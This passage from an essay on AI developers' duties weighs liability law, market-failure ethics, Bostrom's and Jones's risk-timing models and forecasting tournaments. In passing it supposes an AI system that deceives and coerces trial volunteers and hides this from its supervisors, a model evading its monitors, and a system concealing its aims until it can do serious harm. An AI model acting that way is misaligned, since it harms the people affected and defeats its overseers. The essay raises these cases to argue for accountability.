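The example also assumes that the victims would win in court, which they might not. Under ordinary negligence law, they would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts interpret this narrowly. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, compares this to an SUV driver hitting a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been safer. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should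 have built such a powerful system at all.

Friedman's executive would probably release the model, since she would break no law and deceive nobody, although ethical custom might stop her. The company profits only because it could never pay for all the damage it might do, so Heath's executive must not release the model if the benefits to other people are too small to make up the difference. She can see where the profit comes from by asking what the company would do if it had to pay for all that damage, without predicting what life will be like in 2300.

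### If the owners would die too

Some people deny that human extinction is an externality. The company's owners would die along with everyone else, so they already have a strong reason to prevent it. If they release a dangerous model anyway, they have presumably misjudged the risk, and they need better information rather than a larger financial penalty.

In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan 2024), Weil replies that your own death is bad for you, but you do not feel the deaths of eight billion people and the loss of all future civilisation nearly as much as you would if the whole loss were yours. Suppose 1,000 shareholders would split the $200 million equally, and the early release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. Each shareholder gains $200,000. US regulators value a life at about $10 million in setting safety rules, so the risk to each shareholder's own life is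 worth $10,000. If they weigh only these two amounts, all of them should vote for the release. But the same risk to eight billion people is worth $80 trillion, and the shareholders bear only one part in eight million of it. Most of them also care about their families, but they would have to care about a huge number of strangers to take the full risk into account.

The objection also applies only to extinction. The owners might well survive a disaster that killed a million people, and a lock-in that began after their deaths would not harm them.

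However, the threat of having to pay damages will not restrain a company that is sure nothing will go wrong. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, suggests requiring developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. The company would then have to convince an insurer, which has its own money at stake and is likely to be more cautious.

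### Paying for near misses

Weil wants developers to be as cautious as they would be if they owned the world. If a company thought releasing a model carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, he would want it to wait six months for better tools for understanding the model. But nobody can sue after extinction, and a bankrupt company cannot pay for a lesser catastrophe. He therefore proposes that courts charge companies for these risks when a smaller harm occurs.

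In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug causes $100,000 of damage to each of 100 people, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss was 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, which is divided among the 100 victims, so each receives an extra $20 million in punitive damages.

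The same idea applies to the early release. The company could not pay $900 billion of the possible damage, which amounts to an expected loss of $900 million. If every such release led to a lawsuit over some smaller accident, punitive damages of $900 million would raise the company's expected bill to the full $1 billion. If only one release in ten led to such a lawsuit, the punitive damages would have to be $9 billion. That is close to the limit of current insurance policies, which Weil told Filan is roughly $10 billion.

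The proposal faces legal obstacles. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award damages many times larger than the harm. In the clinical trial, the damages would be 200 times larger. The proposal also depends on small accidents happening before large ones, and a system that hid its aims until it could do serious harm might not cause any small accidents first.

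The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. Strict liability would make the $100 million in the example more certain, but it would not by itself enable the company to pay more than $100 billion. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability could duplicate insurance that people already have and raise costs enough to hurt the people it is meant to protect. This worry is more serious for everyday accidents than for uninsurable catastrophes.

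Friedman could support any of these laws, since they would change the rules of the game for every company. But until governments pass them, his view still allows an executive to take the gamble.

### People who cannot buy, sue or bargain

Heath's approach seems easy to extend to future people, because a cost the company does not pay is an externality whether it arises next week or in 2300. Rauterberg applies the approach to climate change, which will do much of its damage to people not yet born. To stop exploiting this market failure, ExxonMobil would have to pay about $85 per ton of carbon dioxide, according to the estimate he uses.

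But Heath justifies markets and their rules by the benefits of cooperation to those who take part. Someone born in 2300 cannot do anything for us in return, so it is unclear why we should owe her anything. In *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, Heath appeals to indirect reciprocity, in which the person you help need not be the person who helped you. For example, workers may support today's pensioners because they expect the next generation of workers to support them. A chain of such arrangements could connect generations that never meet.

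*Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (1999) argues that Heath's model still permits policies that use up resources or treat later generations unfairly. If everyone now alive agreed to release an AI system that would make them rich for eighty years and then lead to a lock-in, parents, children and grandchildren could all keep their promises to one another. Most of the people who made the agreement would be dead before anyone suffered.

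*A Contract on Future Generations?* argues that the problem between generations is worse than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides do better if both cooperate, so each has something to offer the other. But we gain nothing if people in 2300 show restraint, and they cannot reward us for showing it now.

The non-identity problem creates a further difficulty. Under Pareto's standard, a change is objectionable only if it makes someone worse off. Most people alive in 2300 would not have existed without the early release, so the standard would not count harms to them against it. Rauterberg thinks Heath needs a looser standard anyway, under which a change is efficient if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do. That standard would let a company expose some people to grave danger whenever others gained enough, and people who object to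 imposing risks without agreement would reject it.

Heath's approach can therefore protect future people only if we have some other reason to count their losses. Longtermists have such a reason, and so does Kumar, who argues that we must be able to justify to future people the risks we take. But someone who thinks morality is only about mutual benefit could accept every rule for today's markets and still ignore the people of 2300.

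### When markets are never perfect

Real markets never meet the ideal conditions, so it is hard to know how a company should act as if they did. Endörfer and Larue (2022), in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that Heath asks either too much or too little of companies. Suppose a factory pollutes a river. The best level of pollution may not be zero, because people downstream may prefer cheap goods and slightly dirty water to expensive goods and clean water. To find it, the factory's managers would need to know how much cleaner water was worth to each person downstream. Similarly, an AI developer would need to know how much another week of testing was worth to billions of people, which is too much to ask.

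Heath sometimes suggests the more modest aim that each deal benefit both sides. But a customer who overpays a monopolist may still be better off than without the product. And a deal that is good for both sides can ruin somebody else. In Endörfer and Larue's example, Ann grows red apples and has no savings. Blue apples become fashionable, the price of red apples collapses, and Ann starves. This is not a market failure, because prices are supposed to change when demand changes.

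A translator who loses her work to a cheaper AI model is in a position similar to Ann's. So are many people in Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, who lose their influence because AI does their jobs for less. Heath's approach forbids a company from gambling with $1 trillion of other people's property, but it might permit most of the steps by which people lose control of their economy.

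Heath admits that a firm would soon go out of business if it were the only one following his rules, but he insists that other people's wrongdoing does not cancel its duty. Endörfer and Larue doubt that he can say this, because his rules are meant to make markets efficient, and if other firms' behaviour makes that impossible, it is unclear why one firm should still follow them. This is a good objection to a general duty to act as if markets were perfect. But a firm can still prevent harm in an imperfect market. In the example above, waiting saves society $800 million in expectation, as long as no rival takes the same gamble.

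Endörfer and Larue would let companies make deals that benefit both sides, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly or exploit market failures when they can foresee severe harm to third parties. A developer could follow this rule without knowing the ideal amount of testing. It would only need to recognise that the possible harm was severe and that the victims had not agreed to bear it.

Bennett supports Heath's approach but thinks it leaves managers too much discretion. Market failures can partly cancel each other out. When oil producers fix prices, they overcharge their customers but also reduce the pollution that warms the climate. An agreement between AI developers to release models more slowly might likewise reduce competition and make strangers safer. Managers then have to judge which effect is larger and whose interests matter more, so Friedman's complaint that nobody elected them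 applies again.

Bennett answers that managers should seek democratic guidance. They should follow the spirit of the law as well as its letter and, since the law doesn't cover many of their decisions, also listen to public debate. In 2015, for example, the charity Médecins Sans Frontières began a campaign for cheaper pneumonia vaccines, which only Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline made. The companies could not work out from Heath's rules whether to spend their large profits on research or on lower prices, or which customers should pay less. After the campaign, both companies agreed to let humanitarian organisations buy the vaccine at the lowest global price.

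An AI developer could publish its release plans and give critics time to respond. But companies can also corrupt the debate they are supposed to learn from. Bennett notes that fossil fuel and tobacco firms have paid for fake grassroots groups. People living in 2300 cannot take part in the debate, so they depend on someone alive today to speak for them.

### What directors may put ahead of profit

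An executive who accepts Heath's rules still has to answer to her shareholders. Rauterberg predicts that if ExxonMobil's managers voluntarily paid for the damage from carbon, its share price would plummet and the owners would soon replace them. Even if the existing owners approved, somebody else could buy the cheap shares, take control and reverse the policy. *The Generalized Market Failures Approach* (Forrester 2024) extends Heath's duties to investors, who would then do wrong by profiting in this way. This view is plausible, but such a duty would not stop them. Rauterberg considers putting an independent director on every public company's board to make sure the company does not exploit market failures, but he finds this too radical to recommend.

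American law gives managers some freedom not to maximise profit. Rauterberg quotes a legal scholar who says that no state statute requires companies to do so. Courts usually defer to managers' business judgment, although some scholars read a 1919 case against Ford as requiring managers to put shareholders first.

Some AI developers are public benefit corporations, a legal form that makes this freedom explicit. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. The directors of the company in the example could therefore lawfully give up $200 million to finish their safety tests. They would meet their duties to shareholders if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that at least some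 people of sound judgment would approve. They would have to consider the shareholders' interests, but they would not have to show that waiting would eventually be profitable.

The same discretion could also protect directors who chose to release the model early. These provisions of the Delaware Code give hospital patients and other outsiders no right to sue. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balanced the competing interests, and they must together own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A director does not have a conflict of interest merely because she owns shares that would rise in value after the release. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefits at least every two years, but it does not have to make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

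Friedman would have little reason to object on the shareholders' behalf, because the charter must state that the company is a public benefit corporation, and investors can buy shares in something else. But his complaint about democracy still applies, because shareholders who agree to earn less money cannot also accept a risk on behalf of a hospital patient, who cannot vote for the directors.

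## The view that delay does more harm than risk

An AI model might help criminals attack a patient's hospital, but the patient might also die because a cure came a year late. Some people think the second danger is larger, and that developers' first duty is therefore to deliver AI's benefits soon. They can accept that AI is risky, but they think we overlook the risk of waiting because we are used to people dying of cancer and old age.

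Andreessen (2023) argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and he calls the deaths that result from holding it back "a form of murder". In an essay a few months earlier, he called developing AI a "moral obligation" to our children and the future (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2023).

Andreessen also thinks this duty fits well with making money. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its economic value. If that is right, the early release that earned a company $200 million in the example above would create $10 billion of value ($200 million ÷ 0.02). After subtracting the expected loss to strangers of $1 billion, society would gain $9 billion overall. But the 2 percent figure describes whole technologies. A company that releases a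 model a few months early may earn most of the extra money by taking customers from its rivals, which creates little new value.

Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine, and pointed out that AI could also end lives. A company can hold back a general model while supplying hospitals with narrower tools, though this helps less if the general model is also the best at finding drugs. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* accuses investors and technologists of presenting extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty instead of a gamble. Andreessen's firm profits when technology companies grow, which is a good reason to check his calculations, but he gives no figures for how many people might die from delaying AI or from AI itself.

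### What a year's delay has to achieve

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent every one of these deaths. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives. If the delay also lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by x, it would save 8 billion × x lives in expectation. The two are equal when

x = 60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.0075,

or 0.75 percentage points. For a six-month delay, the figure is about 0.375 points.

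This calculation depends on how much the delay lowers the risk, not on how high the risk is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and each year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. The first year lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.81, so each of these years is worth the wait. The fourth would lower it by only 0.73 points, so the developer should release the system after three years, even though the risk is still above 7 percent.

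The table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. The third row uses Thorstad's simple model with an extinction risk of 20 percent a century, in which humanity's future is worth five centuries of 10 billion lives each. The last row uses Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people.

| Assumptions | Lives lost through a year's delay | Lives lost in a catastrophe | Cut in risk needed to break even |
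|---|---|---|---|
| AI prevents every death; only present people count | 60 million | 8 billion | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths; only present people count | 6 million | 8 billion | 0.075 points |
| AI prevents every death; the future is worth 50 billion lives | 60 million | 50 billion | 0.12 points |
| AI prevents every death; the future is worth 10¹⁶ lives | 60 million | 10¹⁶ | 0.0000006 points |

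Anyone who accepts the last row should wait for almost any improvement in safety. Someone who counts only present people has to weigh the delay against the gain in safety, but nobody can measure a change in extinction risk as small as 0.075 percentage points.

The table also counts all deaths equally, although many of the people who die each year are old. If a cure gave each of the 60 million another ten years, a year's delay would lose 600 million years of life. A catastrophe in which 8 billion people each lost about 40 years would lose 320 billion, so the delay would have to lower the risk of catastrophe by about 0.19 percentage points to make up for the years it lost. If AI let everyone live for centuries instead, the figure would return to 0.75 points, because the victims of a catastrophe would lose those centuries too.

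### Bostrom on waste and timing

Bostrom has written on both sides of this question, counting different people each time. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though each year's delay in settling other stars means a year without the vast number of people who could have lived there. If the future could last a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1 percent of it, which is worth a delay of 10 million years.

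Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the effects on people who are now alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, since 170,000 people already die every day.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it now gives people a longer life on average than never launching it when

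(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be one in three.

This does not make a 96 percent risk acceptable. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the share of people who die. By the same calculation, a launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity would count as an improvement, because the survivors' 1,400 years would raise the average to 0.04 × 1,400 = 56 years. Most people would reject that launch, so average life expectancy cannot be all that matters.

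The choice is also rarely between now and never. In his next model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying. The best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

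| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense mostly when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. Fast work soon finishes most of the job, so a long delay isn't needed, and there is little point in waiting for work that is very slow.

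However, the model exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. To give people an average of 40 more years to live, Bostrom assumes that one in 40, or 2.5 percent, dies every year. The real figure is about 0.75 percent, because most people now alive will die decades from now. With 0.75 percent in his formula, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but it is much closer to the truth than 8 months.

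Bostrom's other changes make less difference. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them at once, so he also considers people who value each extra year less than the one before. This makes them more cautious, as does caring less about the distant future, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now.

He also expects safety work to speed up once a company has built the system and can study it directly. In one version, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, then 25 percent a year for the next year, and then only 5 percent a year. If the system exists now, the best pause is 1.3 years when the risk starts at 20 percent and about four months when it starts at 5 percent. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it widely.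 He thinks waiting does the most good at this stage, when, for example, a company has a finished model and wants six months to find out why it evades its monitors.

Bostrom does not think his models settle what governments should do. A badly designed pause could move the work to less careful developers or to the military, or turn into a permanent ban. He is more favourable to a leading developer using some of its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

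### Growth and the risk of extinction

Bostrom's results depend on AI making lives much longer. If it mainly made people richer, far less risk would be worth taking. The Stanford economist Charles Jones explains why in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1 percent risk of losing that year costs them the equivalent of 6 percent of their consumption, which is less than the 10 percent they gain. If the risk were 2 percent, the cost would be 12 percent, and they should not use the AI at all.

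As people get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss from a 1 percent risk then equals the gain. When they reach that point depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, which economists call log utility, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer, after running a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having run a 4 percent risk.

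In the second case, wealth can improve life only up to a limit. On Jones's figures, an average American's well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. It is 6 today, and even infinite wealth would raise it only to 7. If people would otherwise never get any richer, infinite wealth would justify a risk of extinction of at most one in seven (14 percent). But the economy grows by about 2 percent a year without advanced AI, and on Jones's assumptions this growth would eventually provide half of the benefit anyway, so the highest justifiable risk falls to 7 percent.

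Longer lives do not lose their value in this way, because both they and the risk of extinction are measured in years of life. The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be worth taking in Jones's second model. The middle column assumes that AI also halves the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
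|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI makes people richer but does not lengthen their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because fewer deaths make the population grow permanently faster. In Jones's example, this makes the future with AI worth about 11 times as much as the future without it. But the example assumes that nobody would ever find the same cures without advanced AI. If doctors would find them within 50 years, most of that advantage would disappear.

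Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent to illustrate the model. He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include that option. After correcting an error in his code, he found that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

### Harming and failing to help

All these models count a death from delay as equal to a death that AI causes. People who think harming someone is worse than failing to help them will reject this. If causing a death counts ten times as much as allowing one, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers the risk from AI by 0.075 percentage points, instead of 0.75.

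Andreessen's charge of murder is more plausible against a government that bans a safe cure than against a company that keeps testing its own product, because the government stops others from saving lives, while the company delays its own help to check that it is safe. The company can still do wrong by testing for too long without being guilty of murder.

A duty to deliver benefits would also require much more than an early release. A company that took this duty seriously would use its best models for medicine before advertising, and would ensure that poor countries could afford the results. It might also spend the $200 million from an early release on bednets, which would save 50,000 people at $4,000 a life. A company that mentions dying patients only when defending its release dates is not acting on this duty.

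### Benefits that come a little later

One reply is that, for most people, a delay only postpones the benefits of AI, whereas extinction would end them permanently. This doesn't apply to people who die during the delay, whom Bostrom's models already count. But the reply is stronger when a single company argues against delaying its own AI model, because a rival may soon sell a similar one that can be used to find the same drugs.

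Other medical progress also reduces the harm done by waiting. Bostrom imagines us becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90 percent within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most people now alive would live to benefit. A developer could therefore make a long delay easier to justify by releasing narrower medical tools first.

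### Who gains and who bears the risk

A heart patient who chooses surgery takes the risk herself and gets the benefit if it succeeds. A company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, many of them healthy. Suppose a year of safety work would lower the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. A 90-year-old man with a 15 percent chance of dying that year would be better off if the company launched at once, while a 10-year-old girl, whose chance of dying is far below 1 percent, would be better off if it waited.

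Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. He thinks the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should favour launching sooner. He expects the effects of people's concern for their relatives to roughly cancel out. For example, an old man may prefer to wait for his granddaughter's sake, while she may want to hurry for his.

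Jones similarly finds that poor people have more reason than rich people to gamble on higher consumption, because extra money improves their lives more. This supports an early release only if poor people receive the money or the medicine. A farmer who cannot afford today's drugs would face the full risk of extinction from the first day, but might wait decades for the cures. By the same reasoning, wealthy founders and investors should be especially cautious, because extra money does little for them. They may hope for longer lives instead, but Bostrom notes that some people may want to hurry for glory, profit or influence.

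## Whether long-run effects can be foreseen well enough to create duties

The case for launching AI early and the case for waiting both depend on how much a delay would lower the risk of catastrophe, which nobody knows. Some people conclude that developers have no duties about AI's long-run effects, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and nobody can deliberately prevent something they have no way of foreseeing. For example, we do not blame the engineers who put CFCs into refrigerators around 1930 for damaging the ozone layer, because chemists did not discover the danger until 1974.

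This principle is right, but it does not cancel the duty Jonas described to investigate long-run effects. A landlord who never has the boiler checked is to blame for a gas leak even if he could not have known which tenant would fall ill, or when. Whether long-run effects create duties for developers depends on how much developers could find out about those effects and how detailed that knowledge must be.

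### Effects that cancel out and effects that do not

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that almost everything we do has enormous effects that we cannot predict. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and many generations later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. If Lenman is right, a theory that judges actions by all their consequences leaves us clueless about what to do.

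Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that there are two kinds of cluelessness. In simple cluelessness, we have no evidence pointing either way. The woman might have a tyrant among her descendants, but she is as likely to have one who stops a tyrant. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so the bandit should spare her because she will otherwise die. The supermarket trip in the Paralysis Argument is similar.

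In complex cluelessness, we have real reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets. The nets save children now, but they also change how fast the population grows, and there are serious arguments both that this will make later generations better off and that it will make them worse off. We cannot assume that such effects cancel out.

A six-month delay to an AI model looks like a case of complex cluelessness. It gives the company time to fix the model, but it may also let a less careful rival take the lead. Suppose reasonable estimates of the delay's overall effect on extinction risk range from a decrease of 0.1 percentage points to an increase of the same size. At either extreme, the delay would save or lose 0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million lives in expectation. Learning that it would also save 1,000 hospital patients for certain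 would not settle whether to delay, though it would in a case of simple cluelessness.

This is a serious problem for anyone who says that developers must delay for the sake of the far future, and equally for a developer who says that hurrying will make humanity better off. But the reasons for and against some choices are much less evenly balanced. For example, the reason to fix a known flaw in a model's monitoring is much stronger than the argument that fixing it will make people overconfident and so do harm in the long run.

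### How fast an effect fades

Even if an action does good at first, later events may make it irrelevant. For example, a company might refuse to help a dictator, but a later revolution would have overthrown him anyway. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models this by assuming a yearly chance, r, of an event that wipes out the difference an action made. The chance that the action still matters after t years is then e^(−rt). If every year is equally valuable, the action's benefit lasts for 1/r years on average.

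| Yearly chance of an event that wipes out the difference | Chance it still matters after 100 years | Chance it still matters after 1,000 years | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Less than 0.01% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1,000 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 10,000 years |

Nobody knows r, and this uncertainty has a surprising effect. Suppose we are 99 percent sure that r is 1 percent a year, but think there is a 1 percent chance that it is only one in a million. The average duration is then

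0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years,

and about 99 percent of it comes from the possibility we consider very unlikely. Tarsney also considers a civilisation that spreads through space, which makes later years worth far more. He concludes that the case for putting the far future first is robust if we simply maximise expected value. But on some common views of the world, it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, so anyone who rejects fanaticism has a reason to doubt it.

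A developer's duty need not depend on those tiny probabilities. In the top row, the benefit of preventing a lock-in fades quickly by longtermist standards, but it still lasts for a century on average. Some lasting effects also take little foresight to recognise. We can know that extinction would still matter in 2300 without predicting anything about life then. It is harder to tell whether a company's choice changes the chance of extinction, and much of that depends on the next few years or decades.

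### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that arises even over a few decades. When a technology is new, society can easily change it but does not know what effects it will have. By the time its effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. People had built cities around cars before they understood the other problems.

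People foresaw some lasting effects of past technologies. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 degrees, though he expected the doubling to take many centuries and thought the warming would be pleasant. When Alexander Fleming accepted the Nobel Prize for penicillin in 1945, he warned that taking too little of it would breed resistant bacteria. In 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead in petrol would slowly poison the public. American officials let companies keep selling leaded petrol, and the last country to stop using it in cars did so in 2021.

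We cannot tell from these examples how often such warnings are right, because we remember the correct ones and forget the false alarms. But ignorance is not always the main obstacle. Officials heard the warning about leaded petrol when it was new and easy to ban, and they did not act on it.

Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve his dilemma. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes we can discover early and correct cheaply.

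### Looking as far as the horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar is more hopeful about foresight in *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He defends "anticipatory ethics", the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design. He admits that people have often done this badly, predicting that the internet would trap everyone in echo chambers, that targeted advertising would turn us into puppets and that AI-written text would destroy democracy. They reasoned from what the technology could do and paid too little attention to how people would use it.

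Lazar would instead ask conditional questions. We suppose that AI gains some plausible new ability while society stays roughly as it is, then look for features that would make particular harms or benefits more likely. For example, AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves will enter an economy dominated by a few big platform companies, so we can expect the agents to concentrate power further unless someone designs them differently. We can say this without knowing when the agents will arrive or how everything will turn out. Lazar calls the range of futures we can understand this way the "technological horizon".

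Lazar thinks this work matters most when a technology is advancing fast, could spread soon after its discovery, might turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. AI fits this description, since companies can deliver a new model to billions of people through a software update. As an example of success, he cites researchers who showed early on that automated decisions could be biased against minorities and proposed ways to prevent it. He thinks this is why the harm has been smaller than their work might have led us to expect. If he is right, a successful warning can look like a false alarm afterwards. But he gives no figures, and slow adoption may explain part of the difference.

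Lazar suspects that even AI that transforms every part of society is within the horizon, because today's companies will probably build it, using systems like today's, in a world much like ours. His method works better for the start of a lock-in than for its later course. It lets us ask a company planning to build superintelligence how voters would stay in control of it, and Lazar thinks a company that hasn't considered this is already putting democracy at risk. But the method cannot describe politics in 2300, because it depends on society staying roughly the same.

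### A tournament about the end of the world

One way to test how well people foresee AI's dangers is to collect their predictions and check them later. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on relevant subjects or "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate about events up to roughly two years ahead. Over four stages, they made predictions, explained their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Because nobody can check predictions about 2100 in time to reward the forecasters for accuracy, the institute tested bonuses for people who argued persuasively and correctly predicted what the others would say.

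The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. They differed most about AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, AI experts gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38 percent.

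Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing evidence, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. Those who were very worried about AI made extreme predictions about the distant future but not about the next few years.

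There are other reasons to be careful with the numbers. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people gave odds, such as one in 10,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought this would have affected the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested whether it did. These figures, like those from the panel of Saeri and colleagues, record what people believe.

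### How the predictions turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
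|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One surprise proves little, but these errors all go in the same direction, and they fit an earlier pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes Jacob Steinhardt's 2021–2023 experiment, in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH.

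Later predictions were still too cautious. The institute now runs a regular expert survey called LEAP. In its *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10 percent chance that by 2027 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. AI did so twice in 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The question's wording caused part of the error, because some experts gave low numbers on the grounds that the prize rules require a two-year wait.

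In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

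Forecasters overestimate some technologies. In the 2022 tournament, they expected machines to be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as the machines actually were. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

A developer should therefore expect dangerous abilities to arrive sooner than most experts think, and prepare its safeguards early. But predicting AI's effects on the world is a different task from predicting its abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy about the near future and their estimates of risk by 2100. AI experts were right to expect faster progress than superforecasters did, but this hardly shows that the experts' 3 percent estimate of extinction risk is better than the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

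### Whether distant dangers are a distraction

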